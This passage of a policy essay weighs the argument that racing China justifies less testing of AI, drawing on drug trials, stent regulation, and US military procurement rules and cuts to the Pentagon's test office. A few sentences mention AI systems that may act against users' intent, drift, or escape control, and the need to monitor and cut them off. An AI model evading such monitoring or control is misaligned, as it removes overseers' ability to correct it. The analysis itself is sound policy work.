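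For pancreatic cancer, Isakov and colleagues found that the best threshold would let through 23.9% to 27.8% of ineffective drugs, about ten times the usual rate. Patients with such a deadly disease have far more to lose from missing a drug that works than from trying one that fails. For prostate cancer, usually much less deadly, the best rate was 1.2% to 1.5%, which is stricter than the standard. They studied 25 leading causes of death in the working paper and found the usual threshold too strict for 20 and too lenient for five, including diabetes and breast cancer.

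The working paper's figures on trial size suggest that urgent needs usually justify more testing, not less. A conventional trial designed to detect 90% of effective drugs needs 1,345 patients in each group. The best trial was larger for 22 of the 25 diseases, including most of those that deserved a more lenient threshold, because rejecting a good drug for a serious disease is so harmful that it is worth recruiting more patients to avoid it. Only pancreatic cancer, liver cancer and cirrhosis were severe enough, given how many people have them, that a smaller, faster trial was better. The best trial for pancreatic cancer had 1,027 patients in each group.

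Losing ground to a rival would enter this calculation in the same place as the severity of a disease, because it is also a loss from going without something that works. It could likewise justify both a more lenient pass mark and a larger test.

The pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. The calculation uses the same side-effect figure for every drug, although some drugs are far more toxic than others, and its assumption of even odds ignores the results of earlier trials. The FDA hasn't adopted thresholds of this kind. It does say in draft guidance that Bayesian methods, which combine new results with earlier evidence, can support a trial's main conclusion. But the first design approach it proposes is still to calibrate the trial to its rate of false positives, which *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a comment on a statistics blog, describes as discouraging.

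### What stents suggest

Grennan and Town (2020) came closer to a natural experiment in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, which studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold open narrowed arteries, from 2004 to 2013. Both the European Union and the United States required evidence that a stent was safe, but only the United States required evidence that it was effective, which often meant a large randomized trial.

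As a result, European doctors had more choice but less information. They could pick from 39 stents on average, against 11 in the United States, and when a stent reached both markets, they got it 10 months earlier. But researchers had published a clinical trial for only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe, compared with 85% of those that the FDA approved. The published trials of the Europe-only stents were also much smaller, averaging 280 patients instead of 1,313.

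Grennan and Town tested whether doctors learned from the larger American trials by comparing European hospitals' use of stents that were going through those trials with their use of stents that weren't. Use of the stents being tested grew and became steadier over time, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the results. Use of the other stents neither grew nor became steadier, although their quality had been about as uncertain at the start.

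The economists then built a model of the market to estimate how long trials should be. The total benefit to patients and manufacturers was greatest when trials ran 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. Trials of that length would have raised the total by about 4% to 6% compared with the European rules, even after accounting for the delay. The less favorable version of the estimate also accounted for products that companies would abandon because of the cost. American practice was statistically indistinguishable from the policy that maximized total benefit.

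The best trial length changed a good deal with the circumstances. If doctors had had no stents before 2004, patients would have had more to lose by waiting, and the best trial would have been about half as long, at seven or eight months. If new stents had varied only half as much in quality, there would have been little or no reason to go beyond the European requirement. This second change weakened the case for longer trials more than the first did.

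Europe also benefited from stricter American testing requirements. Grennan and Town estimate that if the United States had required no more testing than Europe did, Europe's total benefit would have fallen by 6.4%, because European doctors were reading the American results. When the model includes this information, Europe's estimated gain from doing more of its own testing falls by more than half. A country that deploys early can therefore depend on evidence from one that waits.

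Because both regions required proof of safety, the study can't show what would happen if a government stopped requiring it. Grennan and Town also inferred each stent's value largely from which ones doctors chose, and they advise care in applying the results to other products. For AI, the most useful part of the study is probably its list of factors that mattered: how much quality varies, how good the existing alternatives are, and how quickly a test reveals the difference.

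### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Grennan and Town found that doctors learned practically nothing about stents from everyday use. Nobody was systematically recording which patients received which stent and how they fared afterward. If everyday use had been as informative as a trial, at no additional cost, Europe would have needed no further testing before approval, and the total benefit could have been up to 18% higher.

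Whether a country should wait therefore depends partly on how it can learn about the technology's risks. Economists use the term option value for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. A regulator that waits can still reject the scan software if it turns out to miss tumors, but approving it early could harm patients in ways that can't be undone. Waiting is worth more when the possible harm is more permanent. But it helps only if information arrives in the meantime. If the only way to discover a problem is to use the software in hospitals, a regulator that waits three years will still lack the evidence it wanted, and the country will have missed the software's benefits during that time.

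A pilot can provide some of that information at lower risk. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, compares deploying, piloting and waiting. A company that waits can see how the technology develops before paying for anything, but it builds no skill of its own. A pilot costs something now and is worthwhile only if it leaves the company better able to use the technology later.

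Suppose that hospitals try the scan software in a tenth of their departments for six months, and that this reveals as much as the formal test would. If the harm is also limited to a tenth of the full loss, the pilot is worth 16.95. That is less than the 18.15 from testing before any real use, but far more than the 7.2 from deploying everywhere at once, so the pilot is the best choice when no earlier test can reveal the problem. But if even a small deployment could cause the full loss of 60, the pilot is worth only 2.37, because the country runs the whole risk for a small part of the early benefit. Learning by use therefore suits a diagnostic tool that hospitals can switch off, but not a system whose failures could spread beyond the pilot.

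Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study both kinds of learning together. In their model, a company decides how fast to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back, and it may bear less of the harm than society does or take more of the gains. They prove that a regulator who doesn't know the company's private information or exact interests gets the best guaranteed result from a speed limit, a cap on growth that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The company can still go slower. When it does, it has usually seen a risk worth waiting to learn about, and society benefits from that caution too.

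The model doesn't include a rival country, so it can't be used to work out how much a government should raise the limit to keep up with one. Koh and Sanguanmoo also don't claim to know where the limit for AI should be. They judge in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. Their point about learning by use is fair, but a good outcome so far is weak evidence about the risk of rare, permanent harm.

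Faster progress doesn't necessarily call for faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then more quickly. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A government that wants to learn from use while it adopts AI has to pay someone to record the outcomes, whereas the stent market had no one to record what happened to patients.

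## The argument from rivalry to less testing, premise by premise

In the scan-software example, competition with another country justified skipping a six-month test only if the ground lost each month was worth nearly twice the software's own monthly benefit. Whether a real rivalry costs that much depends on the circumstances. The race argument has five premises:

1. Countries compete in this use of AI.
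2. An early lead lasts or compounds.
3. The evidence requirement costs meaningful time.
4. The rival does not impose a similar requirement.
5. The gain from speed exceeds the added expected harm.

The first four premises determine how much a country loses to its rival by testing, and the fifth compares that loss with the harm that the missing evidence could have prevented. Each premise can be partly true. If an American test takes three months and a Chinese review of the same kind of product takes two, the United States loses only one month to China. If China would have caught up within a year anyway, the loss lasts at most a year.

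In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri accepts that countries compete but argues that weaker oversight wouldn't help any of them win, because leads don't last, good regulation rarely slows innovation, and racing without safeguards makes every country less secure. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Premise 1: countries compete in this use of AI

China wants AI in nearly every field where Americans argue about testing. Chan (2026) told Congress that China's national programs promote AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government services. Its military has long wanted AI for attack and defense. But two countries can want the same technology without competing for it. On Krugman's reasoning, faster scans in Shanghai leave patients in Chicago no worse off, so the United States loses little to China except exports by testing scan software.

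A defender of the premise can reply that national strength is the sum of many such gains. A country that uses AI well in all its hospitals, schools and offices will be richer, and a richer country can afford a stronger army. That is true, but any one product contributes very little, so testing it sets the country back very little against its rivals. The reply is stronger against a rule that slows thousands of products at once.

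Evidence on how hard China is racing is ambiguous. After Washington allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying it, although it outperformed the domestic chips they could get. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) infer in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that China is not in an all-out sprint to AGI. The decision is equally consistent with a long rivalry, since a government that expects years of competition may accept weaker models now to stop depending on American suppliers. Chan describes a national effort to make nearly the whole chip supply chain domestic, which supports this reading. A few months of testing matter less in a long rivalry than they would in a sprint.

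### Premise 2: an early lead lasts or compounds

Abiri's main evidence is how fast Chinese models caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. China caught up even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri concludes that a country that gives up safety oversight accepts permanent risks for a few months' advantage.

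The lead has not disappeared since then. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) put it at 2.7% in March 2026. Such percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of Arena's rating scale is arbitrary. Anthropic's top model was rated 1,503 that month and Alibaba's 1,449. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the Anthropic model's answer about 58% of the time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, cites different estimates, by Bloomberg Intelligence, that put the gap at 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and about 3% by October.

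Several organizations measure the gap in months instead. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months. The difference came from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A test on which every leading model does well cannot show much of a gap, which also weakens Abiri's MMLU figure. CAISI is part of one of the rival governments, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, which limited its room to favor American models.

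The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four months or more than 14. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A Tsinghua University dean quoted in China Daily puts the gap at two or three months.

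Individual breakthroughs spread quickly, as Abiri says, but American companies have kept producing new ones, so their overall lead has lasted for about three years. That is better for the race argument than Abiri's 2025 figures suggested, but the lead has not grown much, let alone compounded.

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, uses a similar estimate to argue for haste. In June 2026 he said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. If every American developer held each new model for three months before release, a seven-month lead in released models would fall to four. That is a large reduction, but the delays would not add up from one model to the next, so the lead would stay at four months as long as the developers kept training new models during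 the reviews.

The true loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly from released American models. Arbel and Tokson recount Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Nobody can copy a model this way while it is under review, so the review also delays developers who rely on copying. The size of this effect is uncertain, since Chan thinks copying explains only part of China's progress.

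Chan attributes much of the remaining gap to China's limited access to computing power and capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Testing a finished model uses very little of the American advantage in computing power and capital.

AI that quickly improves itself could make even a short lead decisive. Requiring tests before internal use would slow that process, but requiring them only before public release would hardly do so, because a developer could use the system in its own research before releasing it.

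### Invention and diffusion

A lead in building models may also matter less than a lead in using them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, shifts power between countries mainly through how widely each economy adopts it. Adoption takes decades and depends heavily on how many people have the engineering skills to adapt the technology to ordinary work. One of his cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century, when it trailed Germany in industries such as chemicals but spread machine-based manufacturing more widely because it trained more mechanical engineers.

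If Ding is right, a country could lose several months of its lead in frontier models without losing much power, and slow uptake by hospitals, factories and government offices would be the bigger danger. Advocates of speed can use this to argue for fewer requirements. A hospital that must fill in forms for every new tool will adopt fewer tools, and small delays in thousands of institutions add up.

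Advocates of testing can use the same theory. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that large companies and operators of critical infrastructure may hesitate to deploy the latest models if they can't tell whether doing so exposes them to serious risks. One good public test could speed up adoption because thousands of buyers would no longer have to investigate the same model separately.

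The theory can support either keeping or dropping testing requirements, depending on why institutions are slow to adopt AI. Dropping a requirement speeds up adoption when a hospital trusts a tool but has to wait for permission to use it. But if doctors already have permission and don't trust the tool, dropping the requirement removes the evidence that might have persuaded them. The White House's AI plan attributes slow adoption to both distrust and complex regulation, which gives no general reason to require less evidence.

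### Premise 3: the evidence requirement costs meaningful time

Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that testing slows developers down, which other supporters of testing sometimes deny. They discuss a draft executive order, whose signing Trump called off in May 2026, that would have let developers volunteer their models for government review before release. They call a 90-day review window "a real cost in a fast-moving race", since a lab that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't. They also doubt that CAISI has the staff to handle a queue, because developers had recently released six models in three months. Their concession carries weight because they still favor the review. They think the delay is worth bearing because frontier models pose serious cybersecurity threats.

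Abiri argues that well-designed rules often save time. After Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for reviews in 1992, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. A British program that lets financial companies try new products under supervision cut the time to authorization by 40%. IBM reported that it needed 58% less time to clear outside data when it used shared standards for documenting the data's origin.

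This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Abiri draws from it. The FDA figure covers only the agency's review, not the trials before it, which can take years. It shows that a better-funded review is faster than a poorly funded one, and the British figure also compares one approval process with another. Neither shows that a company subject to review moves as fast as one that isn't. Abiri also points to California's requirement to sell zero-emission cars, which helped create a market for electric vehicles, but requiring companies to make a new product is quite different from requiring them to prove that a product works. Abiri grants that bad rules can be costly. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most.

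The time a test needs also varies greatly with what it has to show. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, found the Chinese model well below the newest frontier models in hacking skills. Kimi K3 was released on July 16, 2026, and the assessment apparently came out before its developer was due to publish the model's weights on July 27. Testers can evidently learn something useful about a dangerous skill in under two weeks, but they need more time to learn whether patients live longer or children read better.

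This premise is often true, but governments control much of the delay. They can hire more reviewers, agree on tests in advance, or let testing run alongside other preparations for release. If a government cuts its review staff, each review takes longer, and the government can then cite the delay as a reason to drop the testing requirement.

The argument also assumes that lost time does harm. A group of senators warned in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that without consistent American policy, customers would have an incentive to move to foreign models, including Chinese ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology replied that the main attractions of Chinese models are low prices and the freedom to adapt them. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, Chinese models' share of usage among the top models rose from under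 2% in late 2024 to roughly 61% in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. OpenRouter's customers can switch easily and probably care more about price than most, so the figure is weak evidence about hospitals or banks. But if Bresnick is right about why people switch, releasing American models a few months sooner would win back few of them.

### Premise 4: the rival does not impose a similar requirement

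China was already regulating generative AI when Sacks, complaining about Biden's order in January 2025, assumed that it would impose nothing similar. Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Companies had registered 346 such services by March 2025, according to Abiri, and more than 700 large models had completed filings by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

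The assessment delayed ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, by about six months. After the regulator standardized the paperwork, most leading models cleared the process within weeks. A delay of weeks is shorter than the 90-day window Frazier and Rozenshtein discuss, but comparable to the voluntary 30-day review that Trump did approve in June 2026.

Graylin and Rosenwasser rate China's review before release as "enforced" and the American one as still "phasing in". The filings show that many companies comply, but not how many applicants the regulator rejected or how many services run without filing. The rating is also coarse, since Graylin and Rosenwasser give the same "enforced" label to China's "common prosperity" agenda, a broad political program to reduce inequality.

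China has relaxed its rules as well. Its regulators dropped a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy from the draft of the 2023 measures before adopting them. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Officials in each country can therefore cite the other as a reason to require less evidence.

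China's review also produces a different kind of evidence. Carvao, in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, describes it as closely tied to censorship and state supervision. A chatbot that avoids forbidden political topics may still give dangerous medical advice. That gap matters a great deal to Chinese users but much less to the race argument, which depends on how long each country's products have to wait, because a month-long censorship review slows a company as much as a month-long safety test.

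The filing rule applies to services for the public, so a company that builds a model only for its own factories does not need to file. The premise is therefore more plausible for industrial and military AI than for chatbots.

China restricts what AI may do in medicine. The National Health Commission's 2022 trial rules for online care forbid AI software from taking a doctor's place and ban automatically generated prescriptions, however well the software performs. Software that helps diagnose disease also generally needs approval as a medical device, which requires evidence about the product. There is little public evidence of how strictly local authorities enforce the prescription ban.

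China's limits on AI in schools are looser than they first appear. In May 2025 the Ministry of Education issued a guide that bars primary pupils from using AI on their own to generate open-ended content, and teachers from letting generative AI replace their core teaching (People's Daily, *China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools*, 2025). But China Media Project (2025) notes that such a guide is neither a law nor a regulation, and that enforcement may differ from school to school. A photograph in Zou's *Guideline to regulate use of artificial intelligence in schools* (2025) shows pupils at a primary school in Jiangsu revising essays with AI two weeks before the guide came out, though the guide may well allow that if a teacher supervises.

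The claim that China does not regulate AI is false. The narrower claim that China requires less than its rival may still be true in particular cases, because China's rules leave out many uses and some of the rules have little force. An official who wants to rely on the narrower claim needs to compare the two countries' requirements for the same kind of product.

### Premise 5: the gain from speed exceeds the added expected harm

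Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, stated this premise more directly than most when he ordered the military to adopt AI faster. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that a system may do something its users don't intend.

The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, an account of a 2026 debate between two teams of Harvard students, reports a fuller defense. The team supporting the Trump administration's strategy argued that the greatest danger is falling behind a rival technologically, and that moving first is the best deterrent. It said the United States could not risk slowing down until lawmakers had written proper rules, because a decisive advantage could settle a contest between great powers. The team preferred an imperfect strategy now to a perfect one later, and counted on export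 controls and secure supply chains to hold rivals back in the meantime.

The opposing team replied that speed alone doesn't make a country secure. The country also has to decide what its military needs, give officials the authority to act, and obtain enough energy and computing power. The team added that faster development could give more people the knowledge to carry out cyberattacks or build biological and chemical weapons. The organizers had assigned the sides and the debate ended without agreement, so it illustrates the arguments rather than the students' beliefs.

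The supporters' argument works better for a national strategy than for a single test. A country may drift for years without a strategy, whereas a three-month test ends with a tested product. Even if permanent inferiority would be a catastrophe, the argument against a test depends on how much the test would raise the chance of it. Suppose that inferiority would cause 10,000 units of harm and that a three-month delay raises its probability by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected harm from the delay is then 10 units. A test that removes a 5% chance of an accident causing 600 units of harm prevents 30 units on average, so it is worth doing. If the delay raised the probability of inferiority by a full percentage point, the expected harm would be 100 units and the test would not be worthwhile.

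The dispute therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured well. Supporters of speed tend to describe how bad it would be to lose the whole contest, but not how much a particular test would raise the chance of losing it. Their opponents make a similar mistake when they describe the worst accident without saying how likely a particular test is to prevent it.

Abiri adds that haste endangers the country that is hurrying. In the near term, AI without safeguards makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier. Later it could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually countries might deploy systems that nobody can control. Abiri argues that rivals soon acquire the same capabilities, so hurrying gives the leader only a brief advantage while exposing everyone to lasting risk.

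But Abiri argues against an extreme position, that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Supporters of the race argument need not believe that. They could want to keep strict tests for biological and cyber risks but drop a slow review of office software. Abiri's argument is strong against abandoning oversight altogether, but it doesn't settle how long any particular test should be.

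Arbel and Tokson point out that the gain from speed also shrinks if it provokes the rival to speed up too. They doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to networks. If they are right, a military lead in AI would be valuable but would not let the United States dictate terms, so the loss from a short delay would be smaller.

### War, medicine and schools

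The race argument is strongest in war. Armies plainly compete, and a seven-month lead can be valuable if fighting starts before the lead disappears. China's filing rule doesn't cover military systems, and outsiders know little about how thoroughly its army tests AI, so the United States can't count on its rival to wait. The last premise is the weakest, because an untested weapon may fail during the fighting that justified the hurry, and the soldiers who relied on it would bear much of the harm.

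In medicine, the premise about time is the strongest, because a trial that shows whether patients do better can take months or years. The premises about competition and the rival's leniency are weak, because hospitals in different countries mostly don't compete and China has its own restrictions on medical AI. The remaining argument for less testing is that waiting for a useful tool harms patients, and that harm would be the same if China had no AI.

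The argument that an early lead compounds is strongest for schools, because what children learn can affect their work for decades. Testing in schools is also slow, since a tool's effect on learning may not show up for a school year or more. But the skills that would help a country compete come from teaching children about AI, which doesn't require giving every child an untested chatbot. China's plan separates the two. Its youngest pupils learn basic ideas about AI while the guide limits their use of it, and by high school they are supposed to build simple algorithms.

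## Military procurement

The race argument is strongest when applied to the US armed forces. They have a formal system for proving that their equipment works, which makes it easier to see which requirements have changed.

### How a weapon normally gets approved

A new weapon normally goes through developmental testing, in which engineers check it against its specifications, and then operational testing, in which ordinary troops try it in realistic conditions. A missile that hits every target on a test range may still fail when a tired crew loads it in the rain. Weapons also need a legal review. Software needs an authorization to operate, which means an official accepts the risk of running it on military networks. That decision mainly concerns security, so an authorized chatbot can still give wrong answers.

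The armed services run most of their own tests. In 1983 Congress created an independent office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to check them. DOT&E approves the operational test plans of the largest programs and of others on its oversight list, judges whether the results are convincing, and reports to Congress every year. By law, a major program generally can't move to full production until it has completed its initial operational tests. Faster programs face fewer legal requirements, including those on the Pentagon's "middle tier" pathway for fielding equipment without the full traditional process.

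### What Directive 3000.09 adds

The US Department of Defense first issued extra rules for weapons that choose their own targets in 2012. The current version is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

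Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the directive's 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), that can mean deciding how, when and where to use a weapon, without controlling each shot. A Defense Department official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the text doesn't guarantee this.

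Both kinds of weapon must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, stays within the time and area its commander intended, and rarely fails in a harmful way. The directive gives no maximum error rate. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", so the strictness of the standard depends largely on who decides what is acceptable.

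Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. At the second review, they check that the tests were realistic enough given the harm an unintended attack could do, the principle Rudner illustrated with toxic drugs and belt buckles. They also check that programmers can correct the weapon quickly and that someone will monitor it in use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need", but this waiver doesn't cover the testing rules. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires that Congress be told of any waiver.

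A weapon can need more testing after it is approved. Any change made after the initial operational tests must be suitably tested to confirm that the weapon's safety features still work. If the change creates a new operating state, roughly a new way of behaving, testers have to examine that state separately, and a deeper change may require repeating operational tests on the whole system. The Congressional Research Service counts changes that result from machine learning among those that require testing. A weapon that learns in combat can therefore change enough that the evidence used to approve it is no longer sufficient. But much of this retesting happens "as directed by the DOT&E", so the rule's strength depends on that office.

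### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth set out the AI strategy of the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, in a memorandum of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum contains nearly the whole race argument. Hegseth predicted a long race in military AI and concluded that "speed wins". He said that the United States already leads, and named no rival in the public text. He compared the risks of moving too slowly with those of imperfect alignment, but didn't estimate either.

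That comparison doesn't repeal any requirement, but it can still lead officials to accept less evidence. The directive leaves them to judge when confidence is sufficient, and an official who has been told that slowness is the greater danger may accept test results that would have seemed inadequate a year earlier.

Hegseth ordered the department to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, authorizations to operate, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. This could mean removing whatever slows testing, such as a shortage of test ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is itself one of the inhibiting policies. Officials could therefore cite the order either to fund faster tests or to skip them.

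The memorandum also creates a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The board can't waive the operational tests that the law requires of major programs, but Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute. The directive lets only the deputy secretary waive its senior review and has no provision for waiving its testing rules. It is unclear whether the board could waive those rules anyway. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board. The same official oversees developmental testing of autonomous weapons and is one of the three people who must approve them before development.

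Other provisions change what counts as proof. Hegseth wants the department to measure success by putting AI in operators' hands and gathering feedback "within days not years", so the evidence would come after use begins rather than before. This is probably reasonable for software that summarizes maintenance records, because mistakes do little harm and, unlike in the stent market, someone is supposed to be recording the results. But early feedback from operators is a poor way to learn about rare and deadly failures.

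Future funding decisions are to rest mainly on measures of "usage and mission impact". Mission impact could be excellent evidence. If analysts with a new tool identify more real missile launchers and fewer false ones, the tool works. But measuring this requires someone to establish which launchers were real, whereas usage is recorded automatically. A commander can also raise usage by ordering people to log in. The department is offering AI models to three million civilian and military staff, so a large number of users is weak evidence that the models help.

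Hegseth did add one demand for evidence, giving the department 90 days to set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of AI models and make them a primary criterion for buying. The other primary criterion is that a vendor can supply its latest model within 30 days of public release, and there is no similar criterion for reliability.

### Thirty days to test a new model

The 30-day target covers general-purpose models, many of which will draft emails and search documents, while the directive's retesting rule covers weapons. The two conflict when a general-purpose model becomes part of a weapon, for instance by recognizing vehicles for a drone. Replacing the model would then change the weapon's software, which requires new tests, and a large enough change would also require a new senior review.

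Suppose the military wants to show that the new model mistakes a civilian truck for a military one less than once in a thousand times. By the rule of thumb for error-free trials, that takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake, or 100 a day for 30 days, with no time to fix anything that goes wrong. Simulation would make this feasible, and the directive calls for testers to use it whenever they can. One of the memorandum's seven priority projects is to speed up AI-enabled simulation, which is the kind of investment in faster testing that a country worried about its rivals should make. But a simulation includes only the conditions its designers thought of, so it won't show how the model handles a kind of camouflage that nobody put in.

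Testers could start earlier if developers gave them the model before its release, as the voluntary review that Trump approved in June 2026 allows. The military could also keep the old model in a weapon while testing the new one, and apply the 30-day target only to office work. The memorandum instead calls for the latest models "across all echelons", without distinguishing weapons from office work.

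Software that helps people choose targets falls between the two rules. One of the priority projects aims to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Directive 3000.09 exempts systems that are not weapons, so a program that recommends targets for a person to approve may be exempt from the retesting rule, even if the person approves nearly everything it recommends. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the directive should cover any software that can select and engage targets, because that software increasingly makes the decisions that drones only carry out.

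Early in the war in Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data labeled as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. NOTUS also reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, but doesn't attribute the mistake to AI. Whatever the cause, a perfectly tested missile would have hit the same school, and only a test of the whole process, including the data, could have revealed the problem beforehand.

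### Cuts to the test office

Hegseth had already reduced the Pentagon's ability to check its tests seven months before the strategy memorandum. On May 27, 2025, he ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and drop any function that was redundant or not required by law.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the Pentagon's weapons testing office went from 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The recovery was uneven. The team for space and strategic weapons fell from 14 positions to three and returned to nine, while the team for land warfare fell from 19 to four and had only five in January. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives a higher starting figure of 126 positions,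 106 of them filled, but the same figure of 30 after the cuts.

The number of programs under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some removals involved no loss of oversight, because the Pentagon had canceled the program or merged it with another. In other cases, officials decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The shorter list makes the effect of the staff cuts look smaller. There were about three programs for each position before the order, nearly six in June 2025, and just under four by January. If the list had stayed at 265, January's figure would still have been nearly six.

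The officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had been assigned more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A halt to a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. The officers also worried that the services could use the middle tier pathway to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. These are the views of people whose office had just lost most of its staff, and a heavier workload doesn't prove that anyone missed a defect. But having fewer reviewers would also make missed defects harder to discover, so a lack of reported failures would be weak evidence that none were missed.

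The law on operational testing and the wording of Directive 3000.09 stayed the same throughout, although the directive relies on DOT&E to direct retesting, set standards for collecting data and judge whether tests were realistic. The cuts affected every kind of weapon, with or without AI.

Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, reduce "bureaucratic overhead" and get the best systems to troops faster. He also said the reorganization supported "an America First defense strategy". Saving money would be a reason to shrink the office regardless of foreign competition. Speed matters to a military mainly because it may have to fight, but Hegseth's stated reasons did not depend on a race in AI. He made the argument about an AI race in January, when the office was already half its former size.

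### The White House memo and the dispute with Anthropic

Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), dated June 5, 2026, told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also set conditions. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, describes them in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz). AI must perform reliably, hold up in unexpected conditions, follow the commander's intent, and remain controllable if its behavior drifts. Nguyen says this means testing a system before deployment, monitoring it while it runs, and being able to cut it off when it fails. The agencies are to build their own test range and methods for independent evaluation. Nguyen reads the memo as requiring both speed and safeguards.

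Horowitz, who served under Biden, finds "more continuity than change" in the new national security memorandum. He points out that commanders remain responsible for using AI properly, as they were under the Biden memo it replaced, and that an update to Directive 3000.09 was already due. He questions whether the administration will follow its own text. The law firm Crowell & Moring was more concerned about the update, which it described in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) as "potentially radically changing the American approach to AI-enabled warfare".

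Horowitz's reading is persuasive, because on paper NSPM-11 calls for more assurance than Hegseth's January memorandum does. But the memorandum's targets are easier to enforce, since anyone can see whether a model arrived within 30 days, while "reliable enough" means little until someone chooses a test and a pass mark. An official who has to satisfy both documents will feel more pressure from the deadline, unless the new test range produces equally clear results.

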